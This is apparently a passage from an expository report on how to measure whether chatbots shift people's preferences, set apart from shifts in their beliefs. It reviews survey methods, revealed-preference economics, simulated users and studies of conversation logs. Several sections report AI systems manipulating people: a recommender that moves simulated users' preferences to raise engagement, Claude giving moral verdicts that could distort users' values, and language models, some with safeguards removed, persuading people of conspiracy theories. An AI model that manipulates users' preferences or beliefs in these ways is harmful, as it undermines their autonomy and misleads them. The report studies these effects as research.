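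Health researchers call such changes response shift. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the values questionnaire) published a model of it that covers changes in people's standards, in their values and in what a question means to them. After hearing about aid workers in war zones, Ana might rate her concern for others at 60 because her standard for 80 has risen. She might also start to count paying taxes as helping others, which would change what the question means to her. In both cases her rating would change even though what she wants had not. Changes in values complicate comparisons in health research, but they are what a study of preference shifts is meant to measure.

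A control group doesn't solve the problem if the intervention itself causes the response shift. *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* warns that trials can then reach the wrong conclusion about which treatment is better. In an example from McPhail and Haines (2010), *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, patients who have been through a long and painful recovery from surgery rate their ordinary pain lower than they did before, because they have since felt worse pain. This makes the surgery seem to have worked.

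#### Asking people to look back

One remedy is to have people rate their earlier state again by their present standards. If Ana rated her concern for others at 80 in January and 60 in March, the ratings show a fall of 20 points. But in March she might rate her January concern at 65 by her present standards, which makes the fall only 5 points. Because she may misremember January, McPhail and Haines also ask what rating people think they gave at the time. If Ana says 70, her memory is 10 points too low, and they add this error of −10 to her perceived change of −5.

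Researchers tried the method on 103 older patients in a Brisbane hospital. The patients' average age was 73, and half stayed longer than 38 days. They rated their health from 0 to 100 soon after admission and again just before discharge, and 101 completed both assessments.

| Calculation | Ana | Patients' average |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 80 | 63.2 |
| Second rating | 60 | 72.5 |
| First state, by present standards | 65 | 45.7 |
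| First rating, as remembered | 70 | 47.5 |
| Conventional change | −20 | +9.3 |
| Change as the person perceives it | −5 | +26.7 |
| Perceived change, adjusted for memory | −15 | +11.0 |

The patients felt they had improved almost three times as much as their two ratings implied. Agreement between the conventional and perceived changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.40. Adjusting for memory raised it to 0.90. On a second measure, which combines answers about mobility, pain and similar problems into a score where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health, agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.98. A published estimate puts the smallest difference on this measure that matters to patients at 0.081. The two changes differed by more than that for 84 patients before the adjustment and for 8 afterwards. McPhail and Haines conclude that faulty memory explains much of the disagreement.

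The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the agreement is partly arithmetic. The second rating and the real first rating appear in both calculations and cancel out:

adjusted change − conventional change = first rating as remembered − first state by present standards

For Ana this is 70 − 65 = 5. The near-perfect agreement therefore shows only that patients gave almost the same answer to two similar questions about the past, asked one after the other. Some may have treated "how were you?" and "what did you say?" as the same question, in which case their adjusted change would equal the conventional one, however much their standards had shifted.

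### Whether the movement lasts

Real changes and inconsistent answers both lower the correlation between two surveys, but a third wave helps to separate them. Under a method that David Heise published in 1969, stability is the correlation between people's true positions in neighbouring waves. If reliability and stability are constant and errors are independent, then:

correlation between neighbouring waves = reliability × stability

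correlation between first and third waves = reliability × stability²

Suppose job-seekers' answers correlate at 0.63 between consecutive waves and at 0.57 between the first and third. Dividing 0.57 by 0.63 gives a stability of about 0.9, and dividing 0.63 by 0.9 gives a reliability of 0.7. With only two waves, a researcher would have mistaken 0.63 for the reliability.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that many people have no real opinions to change. He studied Americans whom interviewers had questioned three times between 1956 and 1960. Answers given two years apart correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5. If people had been steadily changing their minds, answers four years apart should have correlated even less, but they typically correlated just as strongly. Overall support for each policy also hardly moved. Converse proposed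 that some people held fixed opinions while others answered as if they were tossing a coin. This explanation fitted best for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business.

In 1975 Christopher Achen replied that most respondents had opinions, but that vague questions recorded them badly. After correcting for measurement error, he found that people's underlying attitudes were very stable, and that education and interest in politics explained little of the error.

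The same answers can fit both accounts. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits the public evenly, with 40% of people holding fixed opinions and 60% answering at random. Any two waves then correlate at 0.4, and 55% of people give the same answer three times running. Both figures would be the same if everybody had a fixed opinion but gave the wrong answer 18% of the time. Detecting a difference would take a fourth wave, and the difference would be small, with 47.5% of people never changing their answer in the first case and 44.5% in the second.

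The dispute matters for interpreting an intervention's effect because people without an opinion may be easy to sway. If Converse was right that many people answering a given question have no opinion on it, a chatbot could shift the average answer a long way by giving them one. The chatbot would have influenced them, but it would be misleading to say it changed their preferences.

#### Updating or returning

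Kiley and Vaisey ask whether changed answers last, whatever causes them. They compare two models. In the active updating model, a change becomes the new starting point. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed position, depart from it temporarily and return. After Ana's ratings of 80 and 60, the first model predicts 60 in the next survey. The second predicts 70, because the average of the two answers is the best estimate of her fixed position. A single equation covers both:

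expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative and there is no sign of updating. The closer φ is to 1, the more the second answer has replaced the first.

They applied the test to 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked three times over four years, in panels between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all the changes were temporary, about half of these people (129) should repeat their new answer in the third wave, since either of the two earlier answers could have been the unusual one. The actual number was 147. The 18 extra people, less than 1% of the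 sample, are the only evidence of lasting change, even though this question's φ of 0.62 was higher than that of three quarters of the questions.

About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of updating, and no more than 5% of people seem to have changed lastingly on any question. Lasting change was more common for party membership and gay rights, an issue on which many political leaders changed position in those years. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, but Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between two of the waves, so people could answer differently without wanting anything different from a president.

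Measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, so the test may miss some updating. It also cannot detect a shift that everybody shares, because the constant α absorbs it. A chatbot that permanently lowered every user's rating by 20 points would leave φ at 0.5. To establish a lasting effect, a trial therefore has to compare users with controls again in a later wave.

Newer work mostly agrees that lasting change is small but disagrees on how common it is. Vaisey and Kiley reanalysed the same questions with a model that fits all three answers instead of predicting only the third. They treated each panel separately, which gave 536 cases. The evidence favoured settled dispositions in 71% of these and updating in 16%. Only three questions showed evidence for updating in every panel. They were about reading newspapers, going to bars and keeping a gun at home. A gun stays in the home until someone removes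 it, so this result suggests the method can detect lasting change where it exists.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, objected that four years is too short and used panels lasting up to 36 years. According to Edelmann and colleagues, a model of gradual individual change best fitted 297 of the 428 questions in Lersch's study, and a model of settled dispositions best fitted 112. Yet people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. Edelmann and colleagues then measured the share of differences between people that comes from change, excluding temporary fluctuations and error. Across questions, the median share was 9.4% and the highest was 26%. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly reports that allowing for change only slightly improved predictions of people's answers to several British survey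 questions.

By this standard, the chatbot's effect in the first imagined trial, which moved job-seekers half a standard deviation in eight weeks, would be very large. These panels record ordinary life, so they can't rule out such an effect from an intensive intervention, but they give a reason to expect that many shifts measured right after a conversation will fade.

### Answers that suit the study

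Someone who discusses careers with a chatbot for eight weeks and then rates the importance of helping others can probably guess what the researchers want to know. The participant might report a change because they think the researchers hope for one, or deny a change because they don't want to seem easily led. Psychologists call such influences demand effects. Subtracting the control group's change removes these effects only if both groups make similar guesses and react to them in the same way.

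Disguising a study's purpose makes it harder for participants to guess. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing language models. Participants advised strangers on real dilemmas and responded to the value portraits after each piece of advice. The control group read a fixed text under the same "AI assistant" label, so they also knew AI was involved. At the end, the researchers revealed what they had been measuring and let participants withdraw their data. The purpose is harder to disguise when the portraits come straight after the conversation, and repeating them may also give it away.

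A follow-up weeks later makes participants less likely to connect the questions with the chatbot and shows whether the shift lasted, but more people drop out. Researchers can weaken the connection further by putting the portraits in a separate survey, under another name and among questions on unrelated subjects. Participants must first agree to have their data combined, and the consent form has to explain this without revealing the hypothesis.

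Behaviour is harder to adjust to please a researcher when it requires a sacrifice. Ana could claim to care about others as much as ever, but she would have to give up money to donate as much as before. People may still donate more when they know they are being watched, so private decisions are better evidence. However, single behaviours are noisier measures than questionnaires. Given the retest correlations that Frey and colleagues found for risk taking, a trial would need about 70% more participants with behavioural tasks than with questionnaires to measure the same standardised shift equally precisely.

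## Inferring shifts from behaviour records and simulated users

Shops, streaming services and chatbot companies keep records of what millions of people choose. These records often begin well before an intervention, and people rarely make their everyday choices to please a researcher. But choices also depend on prices, incomes and the options available, so inferring a preference shift from these records requires extra assumptions.

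### Purchases that stable preferences can't explain

Suppose Ana spends part of her budget on meals for a food bank and part on restaurant meals for herself. In March a sponsor starts paying half the cost of every donated meal.

| | Price of a donated meal | Price of a restaurant meal | Donated meals | Restaurant meals | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $10 | $20 | 8 | 4 | $160 |
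| March | $5 | $20 | 2 | 6 | $130 |

At January's prices, the March basket would have cost $140, which Ana could afford, but she chose the January basket. At March's prices, the January basket would have cost $120, which she could also afford, but she chose the March basket. If she always prefers more of either good to less, no single utility function can explain both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other. Her choices violate what economists call the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference.

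A fall in donations doesn't by itself contradict stable preferences. If the price of a donated meal had risen to $20, Ana's January basket would have cost $240 in March, and the higher price could explain why she gave less. A higher income can also hide a shift. Suppose Ana got a raise and bought two donated meals and eight restaurant meals in March. That basket would have cost $180 in January, more than she spent then, so her choices would be consistent with stable preferences even though her donations had fallen just as far.

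When there is a contradiction, the next step is to find the smallest change in taste that removes it. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, developed a way to do this and applied it to smoking in Britain. They assume that only the taste for tobacco changes:

utility in year t = base utility of everything bought + taste term for year t × quantity of tobacco

The base utility function stays the same throughout, and the taste term starts at zero. For every pair of years s and t, the following must hold:

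base utility in s − base utility in t + taste term in t × (tobacco in s − tobacco in t) ≤ value of an extra pound in t × extra cost of the year-s basket at year-t prices

The left side is how much better the other year's basket would have been, judged by the tastes of year t. The right side is the value of the extra money it would have cost. If the left side were larger, the person should have bought the other basket. A computer then searches for the taste terms that satisfy all these conditions with the smallest sum of squares.

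A taste term has no natural unit, so Adams and colleagues divide it by the value of an extra pound. The result is a change in willingness to pay, which they subtract from the actual price:

virtual price = actual price − taste term ÷ value of an extra pound

Someone who has lost some of their taste for tobacco buys as if their tastes were unchanged but the price had risen to a higher "virtual price". In Ana's case, the contradiction disappears if the virtual price of a donated meal in March was above $6.67, because her January basket would then have cost more in March than the basket she bought that month. The actual price was $5, so her willingness to pay for a donated meal fell by more than $1.67. If an extra dollar was worth the same to her in both months, her willingness to pay fell by at least $5, because with unchanged tastes she would buy fewer donated meals only if the price were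 at least as high as in January.

These figures depend on the assumption that her taste for donating is what changed. Her purchases could be explained equally well if she were as generous as before but would now pay over $5 more for a restaurant meal. Adams and colleagues prove that a changing taste for one good can explain any set of purchases, provided the quantity of that good differs in every period. Researchers therefore can't refute the assumption with spending records, and they need another reason to think that the taste for a particular good changed. For tobacco, that reason was growing awareness of the health risks.

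Adams and colleagues used data from a survey of about 7,000 British households a year, taking every second year from 1980 to 2000. They followed people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, divided into those who had left school by 15 and those who had stayed longer. The survey covered different households each time, so they compared people at the same rank within each group, such as those who spent a larger share of their budget on tobacco than 75% of the group. This assumes that changing tastes don't alter the ranking. To keep rising incomes from hiding a shift in tastes, they estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money for its previous basket at the new prices.

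Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods, but the price alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the groups. Among light and moderate smokers, willingness to pay fell significantly further for the more educated. Among heavy smokers, the difference between the education groups was not statistically significant, and in several years the less educated heavy smokers showed no clear change from 1980. When Adams and colleagues separated light from heavy drinkers, the difference between education groups remained significant only for moderate smokers who drank little.

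Other changes can look like a change in taste. If the food bank closed its donation page, or the restaurant improved its cooking, Ana's purchases could shift in the same way. Habits carry over from one purchase to the next, which is one reason Adams and colleagues used every second year of data. Purchases also depend on beliefs. In British surveys, the share of people who thought smoking caused heart disease rose from 25.8% in 1984 to 80.6% in 1996, so part of the measured change in taste may be a change in what smokers believed.

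The method also cannot identify what caused a shift on its own, because everyone in Britain lived through the same two decades, so there is no comparison group. A trial could apply it separately to chatbot users and controls, but each result would be the smallest change in preferences consistent with that group's purchases, and subtracting one from the other would not give a minimum for the chatbot's effect.

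### Predicting shifts before they happen

A company might want to know how a new recommender system would change its users before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed learning this from past interactions. They train a neural network on records of what a system showed each user and what the user picked. The network estimates the user's current preferences from this history, and a logit model, like the one used in choice experiments, turns the estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network to match its predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible.

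To predict the effect of a different recommender, they let it offer items to a simulated user, draw a choice from the predicted probabilities, add that choice to the history and repeat. They then compare the resulting preferences with a reference that they consider safe:

distance = sum over all choices of (value of the chosen item by the new preferences − its value by the reference preferences)

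One reference is the user's initial preferences. On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier, offer C is worth 1 to Ana after the advice and was worth 0.81 before it, so the distance is 0.19. But this reference doesn't allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second one, the preferences users would develop if the system showed them items at random. If natural drift alone had lowered Ana's weight on social benefit from 3 to 2.8, C would be worth 0.86 to her, and the distance would shrink to 0.14. Like regret, this distance would be zero if Ana's weight had risen to 6, because she would still have chosen B.

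Random recommendations only roughly approximate natural drift, because they also expose people to things they would not have looked for. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare with users who could take in all the available content and decide freely how to develop, but this is impossible. It is also unclear what the chatbot equivalent of random recommendations would be. A trial avoids this problem by giving the control group no chatbot.

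Carroll and colleagues used the distances to train recommenders as well as to evaluate them. The penalised version was trained to choose items that users would value under their current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, with equal weight on each. The table shows the total value of what simulated users chose, averaged over 1,000 runs.

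| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it could matter to a company that sells advertising.

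These figures depend on perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained network instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it greatly understated the unpenalised one's harm. Judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's value at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. Such a model could help a company choose between two systems but still fail to trigger an alarm set at a fixed threshold.

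These results are now historical and involved no real people. The simulated users adopted whatever preferences they expected to be convenient, and Carroll and colleagues designed the environment to reward manipulating them. The experiment shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but it does not estimate how far any actual recommender shifts people's preferences.

### Testing language-model users against people

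Researchers can also ask a language model to play the user. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres more highly, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Real people also tend to like what they see often, which makes the direction of the shift plausible but doesn't establish that its size is realistic.

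Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared each real user with simulations of that person. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six language models each simulated every participant, using the person's first answers, demographic details and personality scores.

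Five of the six models predicted the average final opinion about right, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The typical error for a single person ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points across the models, while the participants' average opinion of a basic income moved by only about 0.4 points. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but in smaller steps. They were also almost entirely unable to predict which comments people found convincing. When the models had to predict the participants' first opinions as well, all six got the average final opinion wrong.

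The final result matters most for an intervention that lasts weeks. A simulation of Ana's eight weeks with a chatbot would start each conversation from the preferences it had predicted after the previous one. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up this way, which they call simulation drift, though they tested only one round.

The choice of model can also decide whether an intervention seems to work. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. The study collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply, and had eight language models play the original poster. The models were wrong about whether a reply had persuaded the real poster about 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Half the replies had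 persuaded the real posters, but the error rates imply that the simulated posters were persuaded by about 80% of all replies with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and about 33% with GLM-4.7. The models did no better or worse on posts about values, which made up 45% of the total, than on posts about facts or policies.

Simulated people may also drift too little when left alone. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tracked the topics that interested users over three months and found an average drift rate of 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for synthetic ones. The two groups came from different datasets, so the gap may have several causes. But if a company used synthetic users as the control group for its real customers, it could attribute the difference of 0.46 to its product even if the product had no effect.

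Simulated users may still be good enough for other purposes, such as evaluating AI assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that they can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in this role. However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants and found that simulated users rate assistants too generously. Neither result shows that a simulator can predict a preference shift. Newer models might do better, but in Pohl and colleagues' study newer and more capable models were not consistently more accurate. For now, simulations seem more useful for deciding which interventions to test on people than for estimating the size of a shift.

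### Searching conversation logs

Chatbot companies also have a record of the intervention itself in their users' conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. They looked for ways a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Anthropic's example of a distorted value judgment is someone deciding whether to quit their job who starts to put titles or pay above things they care about more, such as creative fulfilment. Ana's shift could be a case of this if her new weights are not really her own.

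A small language model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated the potential for distortion in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, the rating is mild if users occasionally ask for the chatbot's opinion on moral questions, moderate if they regularly let it decide what is right, and severe if they do so systematically. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations.

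| Potential for distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In many of the conversations about value judgments, Claude gave a firm verdict on whether users or their partners had behaved badly. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them.

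The rates for severe cases are quite uncertain. Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings by having a person rate 50 conversations on seven scales. The model chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is respectable for such a subjective task, but moderate cases of value judgment distortion are ten times as common as severe ones. If the model mistakenly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors alone could account for the whole severe rate.

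The rates also don't measure how many people are affected. If Ana had 100 conversations in eight weeks and each carried an independent risk of 1 in 2,100, she would have about a 5% chance of at least one severe case. But the risk is probably concentrated among people who regularly ask for moral guidance, so most users would face a lower risk and a few would face a much higher one.

More fundamentally, the ratings measure an opportunity for influence instead of a change in the person. If Ana kept asking whether it was selfish to take offer C, and the chatbot confirmed what she already thought, the conversation could be rated "moderate" even though her preferences had not changed. If the chatbot instead brought up salary whenever she compared the offers, her weight on social benefit might fall from 3 to 1. The conversation could still be rated "none" because she never asked for a moral judgment.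 Counts of manipulative cues in a chatbot's replies have the same limitation.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as users expressing regret. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. The lack of signs is weak evidence that Claude didn't change people's values, because someone whose priorities have changed may not notice, or may regret it months later without telling the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also had no confirmed example of a distorted value judgment to test whether their classifier could recognise one.

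Users' approval isn't conclusive evidence either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more positive ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude's behaviour, its users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

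They recommend adding interviews, following users across several conversations and running randomised trials. With Ana's permission, researchers could link her conversations to her answers in January and March, and test whether people who leave more moral decisions to a chatbot show larger shifts in their preferences. But such people may already have been less sure of their priorities. To separate the two explanations, a trial could randomly assign users to a chatbot that gives moral verdicts or to one that helps them reach their own.

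## Telling changed preferences from changed beliefs

If the chatbot convinces Ana that the job in offer B does little good, her ranking of the offers and the price she would pay for offer B can both change even if her preferences stay the same.

Suppose B is a job on a charity's new programme, which will do 10 points of social benefit if it works and none if it fails. Ana's original score of 8 points came from thinking that it had an 80% chance of working. The value she places on B's social benefit is then a product:

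value of B's social benefit = weight on a point × chance that the programme works × 10

| What has changed | Weight on a point | Chance of success | Monthly value of B's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 80% | $2,400 |
| She cares less about social benefit | 1 | 80% | $800 |
| She doubts the programme | 3 | 27% | $800 |
| Some of both | 2 | 40% | $800 |

Ana's opinion of the other offers can help show whether her preferences or her beliefs changed. Doubts about one programme lower the value of B alone, whereas a lower weight makes A, C and D less attractive too. But suppose the chatbot persuaded her that all four jobs do only a third as much good as she had thought. Her utilities for A, B, C and D would then be 62, 58, 65 and 56, the same as with the lower weight, so every utility distance would also be the same.

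Economists have mistaken beliefs for preferences in laboratory games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters took as evidence that people prefer fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) considers six imaginary proposers, each with one of two sets of preferences (selfish or fair) and one of three sets of expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, but two of those four are selfish and do so only because they expect the other player to refuse any smaller offer.

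### Why choices alone may not settle it

Economists traditionally infer beliefs from bets. If Ana is indifferent between winning $100 if the programme works and winning $100 with a known chance of 80%, she apparently thinks the programme has an 80% chance. This reasoning assumes that $100 is worth the same to her whether the programme works or fails. If she already worked for the charity and would lose her job if the programme failed, money might be worth twice as much to her in that case. Her bets would then imply a lower chance of success than she believes:

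implied chance = (0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 67%

Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which state of the world comes about. Baccelli (2017) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that you can multiply the probability of any state by any positive number, and divide the utilities of all prizes in that state by the same number, without changing the choices a person would make. The new probabilities just have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1.

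People may also be able to influence the event they are betting on. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, imagines an Olympic archer who doesn't mind whether a $100 prize depends on his winning, his losing or a coin toss. With $100,000 at stake, he might prefer to bet on losing because he could miss on purpose, or on winning because a victory would change his life and make him more comfortable with financial risk. Neither preference would show how likely he thinks he is to win.

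Observing choices under different probabilities can help separate beliefs from preferences. In a later paper, Drèze describes a sailor who may meet a storm on the way to the Azores. The sailor can take on extra crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. Choices among these plans can reveal his beliefs and utilities separately, but only if the available actions and forecasts change the probabilities in enough independent ways. Drèze accepts that this condition is unlikely to hold in many situations, perhaps most.

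Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, proposes asking people to bet on something that is related to the outcome they care about but in which they have no stake. In his example, a woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering, and money would be worth more to her if he did. The husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which treatment he got, so her bets about the treatment reveal her beliefs.

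Suppose those bets put the chance that he got the placebo at 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. The two figures have to average out at the known 50%, which happens only if she thinks he has a 20% chance of recovering in the trial:

(0.25 × 0.20) + (0.5625 × 0.80) = 0.50

She therefore puts the chance that he gets the placebo and recovers at 5% (0.25 × 0.20). Since half of all patients get the placebo, his chance of recovering on it is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, which is also his chance of recovering without the trial. The method is ingenious but sensitive to error. If she had said 30% instead of 25%, the result would have been 14%. For Ana, a grant that the charity might win by lottery could take the place of the drug, provided she cared only about whether the programme worked.

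### Stipulating the facts

A simpler test is to tell Ana to assume that a job is certain to do one more point of good, then ask what she would pay for it. If only her beliefs about the four jobs had changed, she should still say $300. If her weight had fallen to 1, she should say $100.

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler gave this approach a formal basis. In their theory, people make ordinary choices and also rank imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities. Their own beliefs play no part in ranking the lotteries, so the rankings reveal their utilities. Comparing these utilities with their ordinary choices reveals their beliefs. But Ana might have to compare B with a 50% chance of success against B with a 90% chance. She can't hold both beliefs at once, and no real choice corresponds to that comparison. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent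 utility has to go beyond choices in some such way.

People also fill in details that the question leaves out. In *Job Ads as Signals*, Adrjan, Balgová and colleagues (2026) asked 6,000 German workers to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs, some of which included a public transport pass. Anyone can buy the pass for €63 a month, or about €100 of pay before tax, so nobody should give up more than that to get it from an employer. Yet workers who knew the price were willing to give up more than €200.

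This seems to be because they took the pass as a sign of a better employer. In a separate experiment, adding it to a job advertisement made workers more likely to expect a company pension and a commitment to sustainability. Offering work from home changed their beliefs about all ten unlisted features the researchers asked about, including stress and how family-friendly the employer was. Higher pay also changed what workers believed about the job, leading them to expect a better workplace culture but more stress. Telling people to assume that the two jobs were otherwise identical had no discernible effect on what they would pay.

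This is a serious problem for measuring Ana's shift. If she assumes that useful jobs come with pleasant colleagues, part of her $300 is for the colleagues. If a chatbot convinced her that charities are stressful places to work, her price would fall even if the question stated exactly how much good the job does. Subtracting the control group's change wouldn't help, because only chatbot users would have changed their assumption.

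Wiswall and Zafar's *Preference for the Workplace, Human Capital, and Gender* presented choices between hypothetical jobs as free from this kind of bias. The published version, *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender* (2018), reports that students' stated preferences were related to the jobs they held four years after graduating. This is good evidence that the answers are realistic, but people probably make the same assumptions when they choose real jobs, so the answers could predict behaviour well and still mix preferences with beliefs. Adrjan and colleagues recommend asking people what they infer from each feature and designing the questions around the most important inferences.

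### Measuring beliefs and equalising information

Manski recommends asking people for their beliefs as probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. Suppose Ana now puts the programme's chance of success at 60%, down from 80%, and the value she places on B's social benefit has fallen from $2,400 to $800. Her weight on a point is now 8 ÷ (0.6 × 10), or 1.33, so both her beliefs and her preferences have changed.

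The share of the $1,600 fall attributed to her preferences depends on which belief the researcher holds fixed. The lower weight reduces the value by $1,333 at her old belief of 80% (from $2,400 to $1,067), but by $1,000 at her new belief of 60% (from $1,800 to $800). Neither figure is more correct, so researchers running a trial should choose one in advance or report both.

Errors in the stated belief also distort the estimated preference. If Ana said 60% but really thought 40%, her weight would be 2 instead of 1.33. Preferences can also influence beliefs. She might lose interest in good causes and then tell herself that the programme won't work, because that makes refusing the job more comfortable. Adjusting for her changed belief would then hide part of a real preference shift.

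Comparing only the users and controls who ended up with the same beliefs undermines the random assignment. Someone who still trusts the programme after eight weeks with a chatbot that casts doubt on it is probably more idealistic than someone whose trust nobody challenged.

Researchers could instead give the control group the same facts that the chatbot gives its users. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, provide evidence that this wouldn't make the groups' beliefs equal. They ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025 (1,042 participants). People who suspected a conspiracy discussed it with an AI that argued against it, read a list of the known facts, or talked to the AI about something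 unrelated.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the debate lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the unrelated chat. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list lowered belief by only about one point. In conversation, the AI could answer each person's own reasons, and in the Trump experiment it often urged caution or asked questions because few facts were available. A difference that remains after both groups receive the same facts may therefore come from beliefs, so a trial needs to measure beliefs in both groups.

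A shift can also last or spread without being a change in preferences. About a month after the Kirk experiment, people who had debated with the AI scored 3.3 points lower than the other participants on belief in conspiracy theories in general, although the two groups' beliefs about a more recent attack did not differ. If a chatbot convinced Ana that good causes rarely achieve anything, she might vote and donate differently for years, much as she would after value drift.

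### Correcting the information

If the chatbot had falsely told Ana that an earlier version of the programme failed, researchers could correct the claim and ask for her price again. If she returned to her original price, that would suggest she had been acting on the false belief.

The largest test of such corrections measured only beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. An AI then argued either for or against it, usually for five to ten minutes.

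| AI model | Participants | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The fourth experiment used four newer models. When told to argue for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

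Everyone who had heard the AI argue for a theory then learned that it might have used false claims, and talked to a second AI that rebutted them. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief also ended slightly below its starting level.

The reversal shows that people would still give up the new belief minutes after acquiring it. It doesn't show how long the correction lasted, because Costello and colleagues measured belief only immediately afterwards. Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory received the correction, so there was no uncorrected group for comparison. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they were embarrassed to have been fooled.

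Belief fell below its starting point, which matters for Ana. A correction is itself a persuasive conversation, and learning that someone lied in favour of an idea is a reason to distrust the idea. If Ana's price fell from $300 to $100 and then overshot in the same proportion, it would end at about $385. If it ended at exactly $300, she might therefore care less than she did at the start, with an excessively favourable new belief about the programme making up the difference.

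A price that stays at $100 is just as hard to interpret. Ana may care less about social benefit, or she may not believe the correction. The chatbot may also have misled her without saying anything false. When told to use only accurate claims, GPT-4o still made people more inclined to believe the theories, though only 5.9% of its claims in favour of them were clearly false. It could select suggestive facts and leave out their context, and correcting false statements does not undo the effect of that.

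A better test would randomly give the correction to some chatbot users and some controls, then measure everyone's beliefs and prices again weeks later. That would separate the effect of the correction from the fading of the original shift. Researchers would still need to ask about stipulated facts to tell whether any remaining difference was in preferences.

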